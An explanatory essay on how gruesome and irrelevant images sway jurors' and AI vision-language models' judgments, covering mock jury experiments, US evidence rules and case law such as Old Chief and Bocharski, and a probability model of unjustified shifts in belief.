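# How images prejudice moral and legal judgment, and what that means for AI systems that judge text and images

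## What it means for a picture to prejudice a judgment

A picture prejudices a judgment when it changes the decision more than the information in it justifies. This is an old problem in law, and American judges can keep a photograph from a jury because of it. Psychologists have studied the effect in simulated trials since the 1970s, mostly with pictures of injuries. It has recently become a problem in computing too, because companies and researchers now ask AI models to judge material that contains images.

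Suppose two jurors are deciding a driver's lawsuit against a manufacturer. The driver veered off a highway and hit a guardrail, which broke away, pierced the front of his car and severed his leg. Both jurors read the same testimony, including a medical expert's account of the injury, but only one sees a photograph of the leg on a table, with medical staff working on it. That juror finds for the driver, and the other finds for the company. Is either of them wrong?

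The two verdicts alone can't show whether the photograph made the difference, because jurors vary and these two might have disagreed without it. It is better to start with the question they had to answer. *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses* (Salerno and Phalen, 2020) reports an experiment with 211 online participants, based on a real lawsuit. Both sides accepted that the guardrail had cut off the driver's leg. They disagreed about whether the company had knowingly cut corners by making a part of the guardrail smaller. A picture of a severed leg is not evidence of what the company knew. If it pushes people toward one answer anyway, that push is an error, even when the verdict happens to be right.

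The photograph had an indirect effect on verdicts. Participants who saw it reported more disgust, and those who reported more disgust were more likely to find against the company. Salerno and Phalen assigned the photograph at random but could not assign disgust, so the link between disgust and verdict is a correlation. The photograph did not change how much money participants awarded.

### Trials, real and simulated

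The U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines evidence as any material, object or information that a party uses to persuade the factfinder. The factfinder decides what happened, and may be a juror, a jury, or a judge sitting without a jury. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt to get a conviction, which is a judgment of guilt. In a civil case, a plaintiff sues a defendant, and the factfinder decides whether the defendant is liable, meaning legally responsible for the harm. The plaintiff usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A defendant who loses may have to pay damages, a sum of money meant to compensate for the loss or, sometimes, to punish. In either kind of trial, a small influence can change the verdict if the rest of the evidence falls close to the standard of proof.

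The standard solution to the puzzle about the two jurors is the mock jury study. Many people read or watch the same trial, and the researchers randomly vary one part of it, here the photograph. With enough people in each group, the differences in temperament roughly cancel out, leaving the effect of the photograph. These studies are less realistic than a trial, since a mock juror's verdict can't take away anyone's money or liberty.

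Liability and damages are separate questions, so a photograph can be proper evidence on one and improper on the other. Edelman (2009), in *The Impact of Graphic Injury Photographs on Liability Verdicts*, tested how injury photographs affect decisions about liability. In the test case, an 11-month-old had burned his hands in the steam from a vaporizer, and the suit claimed that the product was defective and its warning labels inadequate. Edelman, a trial consultant, wrote the story to favour the manufacturer slightly. Among participants who saw no pictures of the injury, 58% found for the manufacturer. Among those who saw the fresh burns, 51% found for the child. Another group saw the burns and also the defence's photographs of the hands more than a year later, after skin grafts, and 60% of that group found for the manufacturer. Healed hands are no better evidence about a vaporizer's design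 than burned ones, so the defence's pictures appear to have offset one improper influence with another. Edelman doesn't report the number of participants, so it is unclear how reliable the percentages are.

The burn photographs also raised the typical award for pain and suffering. Edelman considers this proper because the jury has to work out how bad the injury was. It is certainly the right kind of effect, but it is harder to say whether the increase was the right size, because nobody knows what the correct award would have been.

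Even the line between the two questions is debatable. In a comment on Edelman's article, a civil litigation consultant advised plaintiffs' lawyers to present the burn as a harm that the manufacturer should have foreseen and warned against, which would make the photograph relevant to liability too. That argument might work if the parties dispute how badly steam can burn, but it is weaker in Edelman's experiment, where every participant had already read a description of the injuries.

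### When the difference is an error

The comparison of the two jurors assumes that the words and the picture contain the same facts, but whether they do is not always clear. In *Emotion, Proof and Prejudice*, Bandes and Salerno discuss a Tennessee case, *State v. Collins*, in which a college student was accused of knowingly drowning her newborn baby. The trial judge first thought that witnesses had described the baby well enough, but after a recess he changed his mind and admitted photographs. He said of the baby's weight, seven pounds and six ounces, "I can't picture that in my mind", but he could when he had the photographs in front of him. An appeals court reversed the ruling, finding that the photographs added nothing to the medical testimony on any contested issue.

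The trial judge did get something from the photographs that he had not got from the number, though the appeals court seems right that it did not help show what the student knew. Still, the episode shows that prejudice cannot be defined as any difference between the judgments of a juror who reads a description and one who sees a picture. The juror who reads may have pictured too little. A photograph can correct that, and the correction is a gain if what it shows matters to the decision.

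A change in judgment is therefore an error only to the extent that the picture's information does not justify it. We can call this unjustified part the excess shift. Lawyers distinguish the probative value of evidence, roughly how much it should count, from unfair prejudice, its tendency to push a decision on an improper basis. Most cases are less clear-cut than the guardrail case, where the photograph only repeated information that nobody disputed. The justified part there is close to zero, so nearly any shift on liability is excess.

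Written descriptions can have this effect too. In *From Compassion to Compensation*, participants read a summary of a personal-injury case, and plaintiffs with more severe injuries won more often even though the evidence of liability stayed the same. Severity had this effect by changing how participants felt about the two parties. A study of photographs therefore has to hold the injury constant, or it will attribute the injury's effect to the picture. Salerno and Phalen did this by including the medical details in every version of the testimony.

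Still, pictures deserve separate attention. People know that witnesses choose their words, and lawyers can cross-examine them about those words. A photographer also chooses the framing, distance and moment, but viewers tend to overlook those choices and focus on what the photograph shows. Bandes and Salerno find the same habit in court opinions, where judges sometimes treat a photograph as a plain copy of reality and attribute its whole emotional effect to the crime.

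### Three roles of a picture

The photographs discussed so far have all been evidence. Pictures can also have other roles in a decision, and what it means to be prejudiced by a picture depends on its role.

In content moderation, where a platform finds and acts on posts that break its rules, the picture is ordinarily part of what is being judged. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) assembled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and judged each by hand, text and images together, against the platform's labels, which include graphic media, self-harm and threat. A moderator who applies the graphic-media label because a photograph is gruesome has reasoned correctly, since gruesomeness is relevant to that label. The picture prejudices the judgment when the moderator's reaction to it also affects their decision about a rule it does not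 break. For example, a moderator shaken by a bloody photograph of an injured protester might also label the post a threat, even though the caption is sober and nobody in the post has threatened anyone.

When a picture is evidence, the factfinder uses it to judge an event outside the picture. A photograph of a gunshot wound may show the bullet's path, and a juror should use it for that. But the juror goes wrong by treating the horror of the wound as a sign that the defendant fired the gun. Evidence is the hardest role to police because the same image has the useful and the harmful effect at once. The feeling may even be relevant. Bandes and Salerno give the example of a jury deciding on a death sentence, where outrage at the photographs may help jurors appraise how heinous the murder was. The same outrage should not influence a judgment of whether the defendant committed it.

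Sometimes a picture only accompanies the text, like a columnist's portrait beside the column. The clearest example is *Judging by Appearances?* (Basu, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), which tested vision-language models (VLMs), AI models that take images and text together and answer in text. The study paired the written facts of Indian bail cases with mugshots of prisoners from Illinois and asked VLMs whether to grant bail. The person in the photograph had no connection with the case, so we can call any influence of the face on the answer an error without knowing whether the accused deserved bail.

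A picture's role depends on the question being judged. A mugshot in a stranger's bail papers is irrelevant to the bail decision, but it becomes evidence if a witness says the robber had a scar on his chin, and it becomes the object of judgment if someone posts it online and a moderator has to decide whether the post is harassment. American evidence law treats relevance in the same way. The drafters' notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) describe it as a relation between an item of evidence and a matter that a party may prove, not a property of the item alone. The notes similarly distinguish between uses of a person's character. If a plaintiff sues someone for carelessly entrusting a car to an incompetent driver, the driver's incompetence is part of the claim. But if a lawyer offers a man's violent temper to show that he started a fight, the temper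 is only a basis for inference, and the rules mostly forbid that use.

Each role needs a different check. When the picture is only an accompaniment, the checker can swap it and count the answers that change. When the picture is the object of judgment, a new picture should bring a new answer, so counting changes doesn't work and the checker needs to know what the rule requires in each case. When the picture is evidence, the checker needs an estimate of how far it should have moved the decision, which is seldom available. Real case files also mix the roles. A criminal case might include a surveillance still, which is evidence, and a booking photograph that has no bearing on the charge.

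### Why the question now concerns machines

A multimodal evaluator is a VLM used to give a verdict, label or score on material that includes images. Researchers already use VLMs in place of human annotators to label data. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's Not What the Image Shows* that these labels become test sets and training data, which then contain the same errors. Platforms can use VLMs to screen posts. *UNIVID* (2026) describes a video moderation system in which a VLM writes a description of each video for later checks, and reports that the system cut missed violations by 42.7% and wrongful enforcement by 37.0%. In criminal justice, VLMs are still being tested. Basu and colleagues foresee their use in bail decisions, and ran their audit to find faults before any court relied on such a model.

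Gruesome photographs sway jurors, and they may sway models too, but the second claim does not follow from the first. The usual explanation of the effect in people is emotional, and Salerno and Phalen could ask their participants how disgusted they were. A VLM converts an image into numbers that enter the same calculation as the words, so any picture can change the result, whether or not anything like disgust occurs. If a model writes that a photograph is disgusting, that is another output and weak evidence of a feeling.

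The experiments so far give reason for this caution. Omar and colleagues showed VLMs sentences with an idiom such as "kick the bucket" and told them to ignore the accompanying image. Adding an image still changed about a fifth of the labels, mostly without drawing them toward the meaning it depicted. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that most models cooperated at different rates after kind images than after selfish ones, but some shifted after any image at all. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested only text, and found that emotional context shifted the models' moral ratings but did not systematically shift those of human annotators. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models choose differently when a moral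 dilemma is presented as an image, which they liken to fast, intuitive thinking in people. That comparison is an interpretation, and a simpler account, in which images disrupt the models' answers for reasons unrelated to intuition, might fit the results as well.

Research on jurors is still the best available source of comparisons to test on a model, such as a gruesome picture against a neutral one, a picture against a description, or colour against black and white. It is a poor guide to how a model will respond, and it does not always predict how jurors will. In an earlier mock murder trial, gruesome photographs raised convictions in colour but not in black and white. Salerno and Phalen expected the same result with the severed leg, but found no significant difference in emotion or verdict between the colour and black-and-white versions.

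## How the law separates what a picture proves from what it provokes

An American judge deciding whether jurors may see a photograph first considers whether it helps prove anything that matters to the case. If it does, the judge weighs that help against the risk that the photograph will lead jurors to decide for a bad reason. Judges do this without numbers, but expressing the same reasoning in terms of probability gives the excess shift an exact meaning.

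### Relevance, and the balance against prejudice

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in federal trials, and most states have modeled their own rules on them. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the outcome even slightly more or less probable. An autopsy photograph in a murder trial easily meets this standard, because the prosecution has to prove that someone died and how. *Rule 402. General Admissibility of Relevant Evidence* (2011) makes relevant evidence admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule provides otherwise.

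The important exception for pictures is Rule 403, under which a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. In notes reprinted in the US Code (2013), the committee that drafted the rule defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", and added that this basis is "commonly, though not necessarily," emotional.

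Rule 403 refers to "unfair" prejudice because all useful evidence hurts somebody's case. The legal text *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* gives the example of a confession, which would be the first thing to exclude if harm to the defendant were enough. Strong emotion isn't enough either, because jurors can be horrified by a photograph and still decide on the evidence, and they can also decide on an improper basis while calm. Judges often write as if strong emotion were enough. Bandes and Salerno, for example, quote a Colorado court that feared photographs would make jurors "abandon their mental processes".

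The word "substantially" in Rule 403 favours admission. If a judge thinks the danger of unfair prejudice is about equal to a photograph's probative value, the jury sees the photograph. An Indiana University teaching page on the rule scores one strong piece of evidence 9 for probative value, and concludes that no amount of prejudice can substantially outweigh a high score. The rule's wording doesn't support so absolute a claim, but a photograph that really proves something is hard to exclude.

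### A less inflammatory substitute

The leading case on Rule 403, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), concerned the record of a past conviction rather than a photograph. Johnny Lynn Old Chief faced several charges after a fight in which someone fired a gun. One charge was possessing a firearm after a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. He had such a conviction, for an assault that caused serious injury, and he offered to admit that it counted so that the jurors would not learn what it was for. The prosecutor refused the offer, and the trial judge allowed the refusal. The jury saw the record of the assault and convicted Old Chief on every charge.

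By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the judge should have kept the record out. Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, concluded that a judge should compare a piece of evidence with the available substitutes. If judges weighed each piece in isolation, a lawyer could always offer the most inflammatory version of a proof, knowing that the worst outcome was having to fall back on a milder one. When a substitute proves the same point about as well with less danger, the original loses some of its probative value, and the judge should exclude it if the danger substantially outweighs the value that remains. Old Chief's admission proved everything that the record could properly prove.

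Souter limited the holding to proof of a defendant's criminal record. Otherwise, the same reasoning might have kept out many photographs, because a medical examiner can describe a wound, an artist can draw it, and a defendant can admit that the victim died from it. In general, Souter wrote, defendants cannot use admissions to strip the prosecution's evidence of its full force. He reasoned that a single exhibit may help to prove several things at once, and that concrete evidence can help jurors face the hard duty of sending someone to prison. He also wrote that jurors expect certain evidence, such as the gun in a shooting case, and may hold its absence against the prosecutor.

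The argument about hard duties is most troubling when the evidence is a gruesome photograph, because a photograph that makes jurors more willing to do their duty may also make them too willing to convict.

### Why most photographs reach the jury

Salerno and Phalen observe that courts typically admit photographs they consider relevant, even when the photographs are likely to prejudice the jury. One of their examples is *Bucyrus-Erie Co. v. Von Haden*, a 1982 case in which an injured man offered photographs of his injuries and of a crane stained with his blood. The defendant argued that a photograph of the crane without the blood would have shown its condition just as well. The Supreme Court of Alabama, ruling fifteen years before *Old Chief*, upheld the use of the photographs because they were relevant to damages. A judge who compared substitutes would also ask what the blood on the crane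 added to the photographs of the injuries.

*State of Arizona v Phillip Alan Bocharski*, decided by the Arizona Supreme Court in 2001, shows how the balance works in a murder case. Freeda Brown, who was 84, died of at least sixteen stab wounds to the head. The trial judge admitted six photographs of her body over the defence's objection. The photographs mostly concerned her death, the extent of her injuries and how she had died, none of which the defence disputed.

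The court nevertheless approved four of the six photographs, including a close-up of her face, because the state does not have to try its case "in a sterile setting". The other two showed her skull with the top and contents removed and a metal rod passing through an opening. The trial judge had admitted them to show the angles of the wounds, but the prosecutor never asked a witness about the angles. The court concluded that the prosecution had used these two photographs mainly to inflame the jury and the judge should have excluded them. Two of the five Arizona Supreme Court justices would have left the decision to the trial judge.

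The justices upheld Bocharski's conviction despite the mistake. An appeals court can leave a verdict in place if it finds that an error was harmless, which here meant being sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the two photographs had not contributed to the verdict. The justices distinguished this from whether a jury would have convicted without the photographs. The distinction is less clear in other decisions. According to a summary of the Arizona Supreme Court's *State of Arizona v. Christopher John Spreitz* (1997), the court found the photographs harmless because the other evidence was overwhelming and the jury would have convicted anyway.

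In Bocharski's case, an acquaintance testified that Bocharski had admitted robbing and killing an old woman, and Bocharski told an odd story about an employer leaving him $500 under a propane tank behind a library. The court also relied on the jurors' behavior. Two of them had shown physical distress at the first photographs, one apparently trying not to hyperventilate, but the judge thought the jury viewed the skull photographs calmly. The jurors had also chosen felony murder, a killing in the course of another serious crime, over premeditated murder, which the court took as a sign of careful thought.

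The other evidence is the strongest of these grounds. The jurors' calm proves little, because people who have just seen several disturbing photographs may be better prepared for the next, and a photograph can influence someone who shows no reaction. The court also considered the photographs that visibly upset the jurors admissible, so their distress can't have been the test of whether the judge had made a mistake. The choice of felony murder suggests that the jurors paid attention to the law. But it was still a form of first-degree murder, and Bocharski received a death sentence, although the court sent the case back for resentencing.

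Harmless-error review partly restores the incentive that worried Souter. A prosecutor with a strong case can show the jury an improper photograph and probably keep the conviction on appeal. An appeals court is more likely to reverse because of the photograph when the case is close, but close cases are also where the photograph is most likely to help the prosecutor win a conviction.

### When prejudice makes a trial unfair

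Prejudicial evidence can also violate the Constitution, though this is much harder to prove. The Tenth Circuit's *Spears v. Mullin* (2003) is a rare example involving photographs. Brian Spears and Dudley Powell had taken part in beating and stabbing a man. The medical examiner testified that a head injury killed him, and that all but perhaps two of the fifty to sixty knife wounds came after death. The prosecutors kept their six most gruesome photographs for the sentencing hearing, where they had to show that the murder was "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel". Oklahoma law required evidence that the victim had consciously suffered to meet that standard.

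Photographs of wounds inflicted after death do not show that the person suffered from them. Oklahoma's highest criminal court acknowledged that the photographs were weak evidence but decided that their value narrowly outweighed the prejudice. The federal judges found that decision unreasonable and agreed that the hearing had been fundamentally unfair. The two men were therefore entitled to relief from their death sentences, but their convictions stood.

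The U.S. Supreme Court's *Andrew v. White* (2025) confirmed that this protection applies to any type of evidence, not only photographs. An Oklahoma jury had convicted Brenda Andrew of murdering her husband and sentenced her to death. She challenged testimony about her clothes and affairs, and a prosecutor's display of underwear from her luggage to the jury. The state later conceded that much of this evidence was irrelevant. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids evidence "so unduly prejudicial as to render a criminal trial fundamentally unfair". Law360's *High Court Ruling On Sexist Prosecution Has Broad Impact* reported that Jeffrey Bellin, who teaches evidence at Vanderbilt Law School, called the decision a "constitutional backstop" to the ordinary rules.

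The Supreme Court sent the question of whether Andrew's own trial had been unfair back to the lower court, which had to defer to any reasonable decision by the Oklahoma courts. In January 2026, the Tenth Circuit ruled against her in *Andrew v. Tinsley* (2026). The three-judge panel called the properly admitted evidence of guilt overwhelming and reasoned that stereotypes about her sex life did not bear on the central question of whether she had plotted the murder.

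In August, the full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case. Judge Richard Federico dissented. He argued that the panel had the principle backwards and that irrelevant evidence is dangerous because it draws jurors away from the central question. Andrew's lawyers then planned to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Entries tagged with "Richard Federico"* (2026).

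### Illustrative aids

Some pictures are shown in court only to help explain evidence or an argument, and are not themselves evidence. An expert might use a drawing of a skull to explain an injury, or a lawyer might show an animation in a closing argument. Since December 2024, the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids* (2024) has governed these aids in federal trials. The judge may allow an aid unless the danger of prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweighs how much it helps people understand the evidence or argument. Jurors can't take the aid into their deliberations unless all parties agree or the judge finds a good reason.

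Judges made a similar distinction before the rule existed. Bandes and Salerno note that the judge in George Zimmerman's trial for killing Trayvon Martin let lawyers use a simulation in closing arguments but not as evidence. An animation may properly change a juror's mind by making testimony easier to follow, but it should not do so by adding a detail that no witness supplied, such as an angry expression on an animated attacker's face.

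### Other countries, and courts that work from a file

Other common-law countries also let judges exclude prejudicial evidence, but the thresholds differ. Under section 137 of Australia's Evidence Act 1995, a judge in a criminal case must refuse prosecution evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice to the defendant outweighs its probative value. If the danger only slightly outweighs a photograph's probative value, an Australian judge has to exclude the photograph, while an American judge applying Rule 403 has to admit it. In England, section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets the judge exclude prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings too unfair, but gives no formula for weighing prejudice against probative value.

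These rules work best when one person screens the evidence and others decide the case. The Netherlands has no juries, and professional judges decide cases from a case file and a hearing. They have usually seen the photographs in the file before anyone can object to them. An American judge sitting without a jury has much the same problem, because the judge usually has to look at a photograph to decide whether to admit it.

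The selection then happens earlier, when someone decides which pictures to put in the file and whether to print them in colour, as *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) points out. These choices can affect the outcome even though no judge has weighed them. A multimodal evaluator that receives a whole case at once is in a similar position, unless someone screens the images first.

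### Measuring the excess

Rule 401 defines relevance in terms of probability. In *Modeling Relevance* (1977), the legal scholar Richard Lempert explained relevance with the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a left-handed man is on trial for a stabbing, and a photograph shows that the wound slants in a particular direction. An expert estimates that the wound would slant that way 60% of the time if he were the attacker, and 50% of the time if someone else were. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2. If it were 1, the slant would be equally likely either way, so it would not be evidence for or against his guilt. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the greater the probative value.

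To apply the ratio, we need odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule for updating a belief is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a factfinder thought the defendant 40% likely to be guilty before seeing the photograph. The prior odds are 0.4 divided by 0.6, or about 0.667. Multiplying them by the photograph's likelihood ratio of 1.2 gives odds of 0.8, or a probability of 44.4%, but the factfinder moves to 60%.

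| | Probability of guilt | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the photograph | 40% | 0.667 |
| Justified by the photograph | 44.4% | 0.8 |
| Factfinder's actual belief | 60% | 1.5 |

The observed odds ratio is the actual odds afterwards divided by the odds before, here 1.5 divided by 0.667, or 2.25. The excess shift is the part of this that the likelihood ratio does not explain:

excess shift = observed odds ratio ÷ justified likelihood ratio

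In the example, the excess shift is 2.25 divided by 1.2, or 1.875, so the photograph raised the odds of guilt to almost twice what its information justified. An excess shift of 1 would mean that the factfinder responded correctly, and one below 1 would mean that the factfinder underrated evidence pointing to guilt.

The excess was 15.6 percentage points, but the same error looks smaller in points when the other evidence is strong. If the justified belief were 90%, multiplying the odds by the same excess factor of 1.875 would raise it to only 94.4%. This is the sensible idea behind harmless error, since the belief of a juror who is almost certain for good reasons can't rise much further. But it assumes that the photograph did not also change how the juror judged the other evidence.

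The likelihood ratio also depends on what the factfinder already knows. In the guardrail case, nobody disputed the injury, so a photograph of the severed leg is equally likely whether or not the company knowingly cut corners, and the ratio is 1. Whenever both sides agree on what a picture shows, and the picture bears on nothing else in dispute, the posterior odds should equal the prior odds, and any shift is excess.

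In *Old Chief*, the record of the assault was relevant under Rule 401 because, taken alone, it made it more probable that Old Chief had a disqualifying conviction. Once he had admitted the conviction, the record added nothing on that point. The Supreme Court still treated the record as relevant, but took its reduced probative value into account when weighing it against the risk of unfair prejudice under Rule 403.

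Before treating a ratio as 1, one has to check that the picture bears on nothing else in dispute, a condition that is easy to overlook. At the appeal in *Bocharski*, the state argued that the skull photographs also suggested a ferocious attack on a victim whom someone was holding down. The calculation also assumes that the factfinder had already pictured from the testimony what the photograph shows, which was not true of the trial judge in *Collins*.

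### Belief in guilt, and willingness to convict

A picture can distort a juror's estimate of how likely guilt is, and it can also lower the probability that the juror requires before convicting. Courts do not put a number on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but let's say it is 90%. Two jurors, Ruth and Sam, conclude from the testimony that the defendant is 85% likely to be guilty, so both would acquit. Then they see a gruesome photograph that adds no information, and both vote guilty. Ruth does so because she now thinks guilt is 92% likely. Sam still thinks it is 85% likely, but he can't bear to let a possible killer go and is now willing to convict at 80%.

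We can calculate a juror's threshold from how bad each kind of mistake seems. It makes sense to convict when the expected harm of acquitting is greater than the expected harm of convicting, which happens when the probability of guilt exceeds:

harm of convicting an innocent person ÷ (that harm + harm of acquitting a guilty one)

If a wrongful conviction seems nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for convicting is 9 divided by 10, or 90%. If the photograph makes a wrongful acquittal seem 2.25 times as bad to Sam as before, his threshold falls to 9 divided by 11.25, or 80%, even though he hasn't changed his mind about what happened.

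The Supreme Court recognised both errors in *Old Chief*. Jurors who learn of an earlier crime may think it makes the defendant more likely to have committed the new one. They may also convict while still unsure, because they think a bad person deserves punishment anyway. According to a treatise Souter cited, they may also do so because they feel that wrongly convicting someone with a criminal record is less serious.

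Lowering a juror's threshold for conviction is a mistake only if it ends up below the legal standard. A juror who dreads sending anyone to prison might demand 99% certainty, which on our assumption is more than the law requires. If vivid evidence lowers that juror's threshold to 90%, it has had the effect Souter hoped for.

In Andrew's case, the panel reasoned that the sexual evidence did not suggest a propensity to murder. That addresses how probable her guilt seemed, but jurors who had come to despise her might still have been willing to convict on weaker proof. Federico's dissent allows for that possibility. The strength of the other evidence is a better answer to it than the point about propensity, since jurors who were almost certain of her guilt would have convicted under the proper standard of proof too.

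A researcher who counts only verdicts cannot tell Ruth's error from Sam's. In a hypothetical group of 100 mock jurors who read the case without the photograph, forty think guilt is more than 90% likely, twenty put it between 80% and 90%, and forty put it lower. If the threshold for conviction is 90%, forty convict. With the photograph, sixty convict if it pushes the middle twenty above 90%, but sixty also convict if it changes no one's beliefs and lowers everyone's threshold to 80%.

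Researchers can ask participants how likely it is that the defendant is guilty and, separately, how sure a juror should be before convicting. The answers help explain the decision, but only imperfectly, because someone who has already chosen to convict may report a higher probability to make the choice look reasonable. It is therefore better to ask some participants for a probability without asking them for a verdict.

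The standard of proof also determines which errors change an outcome. In the earlier example, the photograph justified a belief of 44.4%, but the factfinder moved to 60%. Neither figure would support a criminal conviction. Under the lower civil standard, this overestimate would turn a loss for the plaintiff into a win.

### Why the justified ratio is rarely known

I chose the 60% and 50% in the stabbing example to make the arithmetic easy.

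In a real trial, nobody has data on how often wounds would slant one way if the defendant were guilty and how often if he were innocent. DNA evidence is unusual because laboratories can estimate how common a genetic profile is in a population. Most photographs have no comparable statistics, and their likelihood ratios also depend on the rest of the evidence, so two careful experts could disagree about a ratio without either making an obvious mistake.

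A rough range for a photograph's likelihood ratio is sometimes enough to show that it caused prejudice. Suppose the photograph multiplies a factfinder's odds of guilt by 2.25, and informed people agree that its likelihood ratio is between 1 and 1.5. The excess shift is then between 1.5 and 2.25, so the factfinder has overreacted. But if a ratio of 3 is also plausible, the same response might be too weak, and we can't tell from the data whether the photograph caused prejudice.

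Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a case like the guardrail one, in which the justified ratio is 1 by design. Verdicts alone would still show only that the photograph had an improper effect, not whether it did so by changing what participants believed or how much proof they required.

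## How much gruesome photographs change verdicts in experiments

Mock jurors who see gruesome photographs are often more likely to convict than those who see no pictures, sometimes several times as likely. When the comparison group sees ordinary photographs from the same case, the difference is much smaller, and some experiments find none. Most of these experiments were too small to measure either difference well, so we know more about the direction of the effect than about its size.

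Douglas, Lyon and Ogloff (1997), in *Impact of Graphic Photographic Evidence on Mock Jurors' Decisions*, gave 120 students in Canada a detailed transcript of a murder trial. Some also saw colour photographs of a real murder victim, others saw black-and-white ones, and the rest saw none. Guilty verdicts were about twice as common in each photograph group as in the group that saw none.

The people who saw photographs reported more distress and physical reactions. Yet the groups differed little in how much they thought the photographs had influenced their verdicts, and they believed to the same degree that they had acted fairly. If that is typical, a judge can't rely on jurors to say whether a photograph swayed them.

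The doubling looks like prejudice, but participants might have learned something about the killing from the photographs that the transcript left out. Or perhaps any pictures from the case, even mild ones, would have had the same effect. Later experiments varied the words and the pictures independently to separate these possibilities.

### A worse crime, or a more vivid account of it

David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty, psychologists in Australia, first studied gruesome verbal evidence. In *The Influence of Gruesome Verbal Evidence on Mock Juror Verdicts* (2004), they kept the evidence against the defendant the same and varied whether participants read gruesome details of the crime. Of those who read them, 34.4% convicted, compared with 13.9% of those who did not.

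Participants who had read the gruesome material rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty than those who had not, even in a version of the case where the evidence was legally too weak for a conviction. So the material probably changed what they believed, not just how much proof they required. It also made one piece of evidence seem more incriminating.

This experiment used no photographs. *The grim power of grim evidence* (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2007) also points out that the underlying facts differed between the versions. Participants in the gruesome group were judging a worse crime, not just reading more about the same one. The savagery of a murder is usually poor evidence of who committed it, so much of the rise in convictions is probably excess shift. But the crime itself caused that shift, as injury severity did in the personal-injury experiments.

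Vivid wording alone seems to have less effect than photographs. Thompson and Dennison (*Graphic Evidence of Violence*, 2004) gave 128 Australian students a murder trial summary with or without graphic evidence of the violence. The graphic version had extra adjectives, more pictorial verbs and more specific terms. Its readers felt more stressed but not significantly more anguished, disturbed or shocked, according to van Doorn and colleagues' review of nine experiments on gruesome evidence and emotion.

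### Any photograph, or a gruesome one

Two years after their first experiment, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) ran a better one, reported in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*. They gave 102 Australian students a summary of a murder trial. The facts were the same in every summary, but only half of the summaries described the victim's wounds in detail. Separately, participants saw photographs of the wounds, "neutral" photographs of the crime scene, or no photographs. The neutral photographs were control images, meaning pictures from the same case without the feature that the researchers suspected of causing prejudice.

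The detailed descriptions had no effect on convictions or on participants' emotions. The photographs had a very large effect, though most of it did not depend on gore:

| Photographs | Convicted | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| Neutral | 38.2% | 13 of 34 |
| Gruesome | 41.2% | 14 of 34 |

The head counts in the last column assume that the 102 students were split equally between the groups, which fits the percentages exactly. If so, the difference between gruesome and neutral photographs is one student.

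The groups were too small to show whether gore makes a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of gruesome photographs, compared with neutral ones, runs from a drop of about 20 percentage points in the conviction rate to a rise of about 26. The conviction rate was 29 points higher with neutral photographs than with none. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 10 to 48 points.

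The size of the effect depends on what gruesome photographs are compared with. UNSW, the university where the two researchers worked, announced in a press release that jurors who are given gruesome evidence are up to five times more likely to convict. In the 2006 figures, jurors who saw gruesome photographs were 4.7 times as likely to convict as those who saw none, but only 1.08 times as likely as those who saw neutral photographs. The press release does add that any photograph, neutral or gruesome, can make a conviction more likely.

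Photographs of a crime scene may make people surer of who committed the crime by helping them imagine the event, as the baby's photographs helped the trial judge in *Collins*. A crime that is easier to imagine may feel better proved. Or the prosecution may look better prepared when it has pictures to show. The neutral photographs may also have affected people's emotions. In *The influence of gruesome evidence on juror emotion and decision making*, a thesis covering five studies, Bright (2008) concluded that exposure to any photographs had similar effects on mood. We can't tell from the conviction rates alone which of these explanations is right.

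Gore did seem to affect some of the other measures in the 2006 experiment. People who saw the gruesome photographs were angrier at the defendant than people who saw none, and found the prosecution's evidence more incriminating. Bright's thesis also concludes that emotional reactions to gruesome photographs, unlike reactions to neutral ones, changed how people assessed the evidence.

A judge deciding whether to admit an autopsy photograph needs to know how gruesome photographs compare with none, unless a milder picture could replace it, as the reasoning in *Old Chief* might suggest. In that case, the comparison with neutral photographs is more useful. Taken at face value, the 2006 figures imply that replacing a gruesome photograph with a mild one would remove very little of the effect on verdicts. This would be a problem for a legal system that treats the milder picture as the safe option,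 but one student's verdict is far too little evidence to establish that conclusion.

### What the studies show together

*Impact of gruesome photographic evidence on legal decisions*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Grady, Reiser and colleagues, combined the results of many studies to get a better estimate than any one of them could give. According to van Doorn and colleagues' summary, guilty verdicts were slightly more common with gruesome photographs than with neutral ones, and the difference was larger when gruesome photographs were compared with no visual evidence. The 2006 experiment found the same pattern, except that gruesome content does appear to increase guilty verdicts further when there are enough participants to detect the effect.

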